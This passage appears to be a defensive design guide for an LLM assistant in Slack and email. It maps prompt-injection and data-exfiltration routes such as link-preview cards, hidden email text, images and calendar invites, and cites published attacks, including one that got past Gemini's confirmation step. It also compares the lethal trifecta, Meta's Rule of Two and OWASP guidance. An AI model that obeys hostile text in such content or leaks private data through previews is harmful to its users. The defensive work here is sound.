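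| Summaries made without a request | Disable for unknown senders; for others, keep with no tools and no other data | A false summary can mislead someone who never opens the original | More messages to read in full | Reasoning alone |

"Documented flaw" means researchers made a real product misbehave through that step. This is good evidence of the danger, but the evidence for each remedy varies. It is strongest for switching off previews on the agent's own messages, since Rehberger and PromptArmor both saw the requests stop when they did this.

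Removing external images is safer than filtering them. Ravia found that Microsoft's filter for external images missed one way of writing an image's address. Google avoids that kind of mistake by showing no external images in Gemini's answers.

The evidence for isolating retrieved text comes from laboratory tests with simulated tasks, although the flaws in Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot were real. For notifications and calendars, the recommendation in the table is to remove the agent's ability to act, because SafeBreach got past Gemini's confirmation step. This remedy is inferred from the attack, and SafeBreach did not test it.

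The recommendation on cards that the agent reads has weaker support, because *Silent Egress* did not test previews that nobody had requested. But Dana would lose so little without the cards that a designer doesn't need strong evidence to remove them. An assistant that sorts links into a reading list would lose much more, so it should isolate the cards instead.

The nearest evidence on unrequested summaries comes from Gmail and Copilot, where summaries misled users who had requested them. Automatic summaries could reach more people, because the software also processes messages that recipients would never have asked it to summarize. The recommended limit would be impractical for a customer service team, because most of its messages come from strangers. The team could keep the summaries and have ordinary software show each message's sender and opening line beside them.

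### Settings for the Slack assistant

Dana's assistant has more enrichment steps than its description suggests. The maker also offers a connection to Dana's calendar and a morning digest of new mail, which the assistant would post in the channel.

| Step | Who can influence the text | Does the task need it? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading recent channel messages | Dana's colleagues and the supplier's staff | Yes | Keep, with no direct access to the mailbox |
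| Cards on those messages | Owners of the linked websites | No | Remove from the agent's copy |
| Searching the mailbox | Anyone with Dana's address | Yes | Isolate |
| Hidden text and fields in emails | The email's sender | No | Remove before any model reads the email |
| Previews and images on replies | Anyone whose text the model has read | No | Disable |
| Morning digest | Anyone with Dana's address | No | Disable |
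| Calendar entries | Anyone who can invite Dana | No | Leave unconnected |

The digest would be a bad idea even if nobody attacked the assistant, because it would show Dana's private mail to the supplier.

The mailbox is the hardest step to configure. The assistant needs outsiders' emails, which sit beside private ones, and it has to post the answer. The designer therefore separates the reader from the planner. Suppose Dana asks in the channel when order 4471 will arrive:

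1. Ordinary software loads the recent messages without their cards and gives them to the planner, along with Dana's question.
2. The planner requests the delivery date for order 4471. It has no other way to use the mailbox.
3. The software checks that the order belongs to this supplier, then finds emails about it from the supplier's known addresses.
4. A reader model without tools receives one email at a time, containing only the text that Dana could see, and returns a delivery date or "none".
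5. The software checks that each result is a valid date. If two emails give different dates, it shows Dana both emails and lets her decide.
6. The planner writes a reply. The software removes any links, turns off previews and posts the reply as plain text.

A hostile preview card no longer reaches a model. A hostile email reaches only the reader. It can make the reader return a false date, but it cannot make it search for Dana's salary letter or post anything. The reader processes one email at a time, so a hostile email never shares a context window with a private one.

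Messages from the supplier's staff still reach the planner, and a message could make it post something misleading. The planner could also request dates that nobody asked for, so the software checks whose order it is. Without that check, a supplier might learn when a competitor's goods were due. If an attacker takes over one of the supplier's email accounts, a false date will look genuine, so Dana should confirm an important delivery by phone.

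These settings make the assistant less flexible. Dana can't ask it in the channel what the supplier wrote about a refund, because the answer doesn't fit into a date field. Instead, a model without tools could read the relevant emails and show its answer only to Dana, who could then copy it into the channel. The answer should appear as plain text, with previews off.

Researchers have tested several of these measures separately, but only reasoning supports this particular combination. The checks on order numbers and dates are specific to deliveries, so an assistant for another job would need different checks.

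### Checking the settings without risk

A designer can use one web page on a server the company owns to check whether previews still send data out and whether cards still reach the model. The page's title and description should each contain an unusual phrase, such as "copper teapot" or "velvet ladder". The page should contain no instructions, and its address should contain no private data.

1. Post a link to the page by hand in a test channel where previews are on. The server's log should show a request from the chat app, like the "Slackbot-LinkExpanding" entry that Embrace The Red published.
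2. Have the agent post a link to a new address on the same server, and make sure that nobody clicks it.
3. Look for the new address in the log. A request from the chat app means that previews are still on.
4. Repeat this for every way the agent can post, such as channel replies, threads and private messages, in case a developer has missed one.
5. Ask the agent an ordinary question about a channel that contains the card from the first step. Save the exact text that the model receives and search it for the two phrases.

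The link posted by hand shows that the chat app can reach the server and that the log works. Without it, an empty log might mean only that the server was unreachable. Each test of the agent needs a new address because the chat app may reuse a stored copy of a page.

Dana's assistant removes links from its replies, so the tester has to temporarily exempt links to the test server. Otherwise the log would be empty even if previews were still on.

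If either phrase appears in the saved text, the card is still getting through. To run the same check on email, the tester sends Dana a message with a harmless phrase in a part her mail program doesn't display, then searches for it in what the reader model receives.

Customers of a hosted assistant usually can't see the model's input, but they can ask the assistant what the card's description says. A correct answer shows that the text reached it, and the server log helps show whether the assistant read the card or opened the page itself. A wrong answer proves little, since a model may have the text and still fail to report it.

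The company should repeat these checks after every update to the agent, its connectors or the chat app, because defaults can change, as OpenClaw's did for Slack. A developer can automate most of them. The checks don't test whether the agent would obey a hostile instruction, so passing them doesn't justify giving the agent more access.

### How the published guidance compares

Willison's lethal trifecta is the simplest published test. The original version of Dana's assistant fails because it combines private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out. Willison says people who mix tools from different makers can stay safe only by avoiding the trifecta entirely. He points application developers to research on safer designs.

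His advice is stricter than the four questions because he doesn't allow the combination even with limits. He also counts a link that someone might click as a way to send data, so turning off previews would not be enough. That is why Dana's assistant also removes links from its replies.

The trifecta is a poorer fit for attacks that steal nothing, such as the false invoice amount and the opened windows. Asking what an agent can do covers both.

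Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

Meta's rule is stricter than the trifecta because it covers changes an agent makes as well as its communication, so it applies to the opened windows. But it is also looser, because it allows an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or another reliable check replaces that approval. Meta admits that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that asking for approval is disruptive or ineffective for some agents that work in the background, which is how much enrichment happens.

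Meta's main example is an email assistant much like Dana's. The designer can let it read only emails from trusted senders, keep sensitive data away from it, or stop it from messaging untrusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

The limits on senders and recipients have gaps in a chat app. A filter on senders that accepts a trusted colleague's message would also accept the card attached to it, which a website's owner wrote. A limit on recipients would not have stopped the leak from Anthropic's Slack connector.

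Two of Meta's other examples include measures that could close these gaps. Its coding agent filters data by author, and its travel assistant can't visit addresses it constructed itself. A designer using the Rule of Two in Slack should apply the same measures to cards and to links in the agent's messages.

Meta also lets an agent switch properties during a session. For example, an agent can read the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This is more flexible than a fixed configuration, but the software has to enforce the switch because hostile text from the web may still be in the context window.

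The Rule of Two does not aim to prevent false statements in an agent's answers, which Meta considers a less serious result of prompt injection. The four questions are stricter on this point because a false delivery date or invoice amount can cause harm even if the agent can only display text.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, ranks risks instead of setting one rule. It updated its Top 10 for applications built on language models in August 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a separate list for agents earlier, with input from more than 100 contributors. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing, reports that OWASP advises reading both lists because many real incidents fall between them.

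The August list moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. OWASP uses this term for agents with more functions, permissions or independence than their work requires. One example is a tool that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. OWASP is stricter here than Willison or Meta, because it would limit even an agent that passes both their tests. Dana's assistant should have read-only access to her mail and permission to post in one channel. OWASP also wants ordinary software to check each privileged action again when the agent attempts it.

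OWASP's list is looser because it is guidance and sets no firm limit on what an agent may combine, although HackerDNA reports that the 2026 edition cites the lethal trifecta as a check before deployment. Some of the defenses OWASP recommends are also weaker than the evidence warrants. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP document, recommends delimiters and filters for known attack patterns, but delimiters alone stopped no attacks in *Silent Egress*.

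The cheat sheet also suggests using a separate model call to validate or summarise untrusted content. This resembles the reader in Dana's assistant, but it protects the model that has the tools only if the reader returns something as narrow as a date instead of a free-text summary.

OWASP's ranking is a poor guide to which enrichment steps to fix first. A community vote determined three quarters of the 2026 ranking, and 6,639 classified incidents determined the rest. Prompt injection came first, but according to Respan it would have missed the top ten if only incidents had counted. The project's leaders think this is because organisations defend against it well enough to keep many attacks out of public databases. Victims may also fail to notice attacks, as the ordinary-looking summaries in *Silent Egress* suggest.

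Unsafe handling of a model's output, which includes loading images automatically, fell from fifth place to tenth. HackerDNA attributes the fall to developers understanding the problem well and being able to fix it directly. A designer whose assistant still displays such images has reason to fix this first, because the fix is easy.
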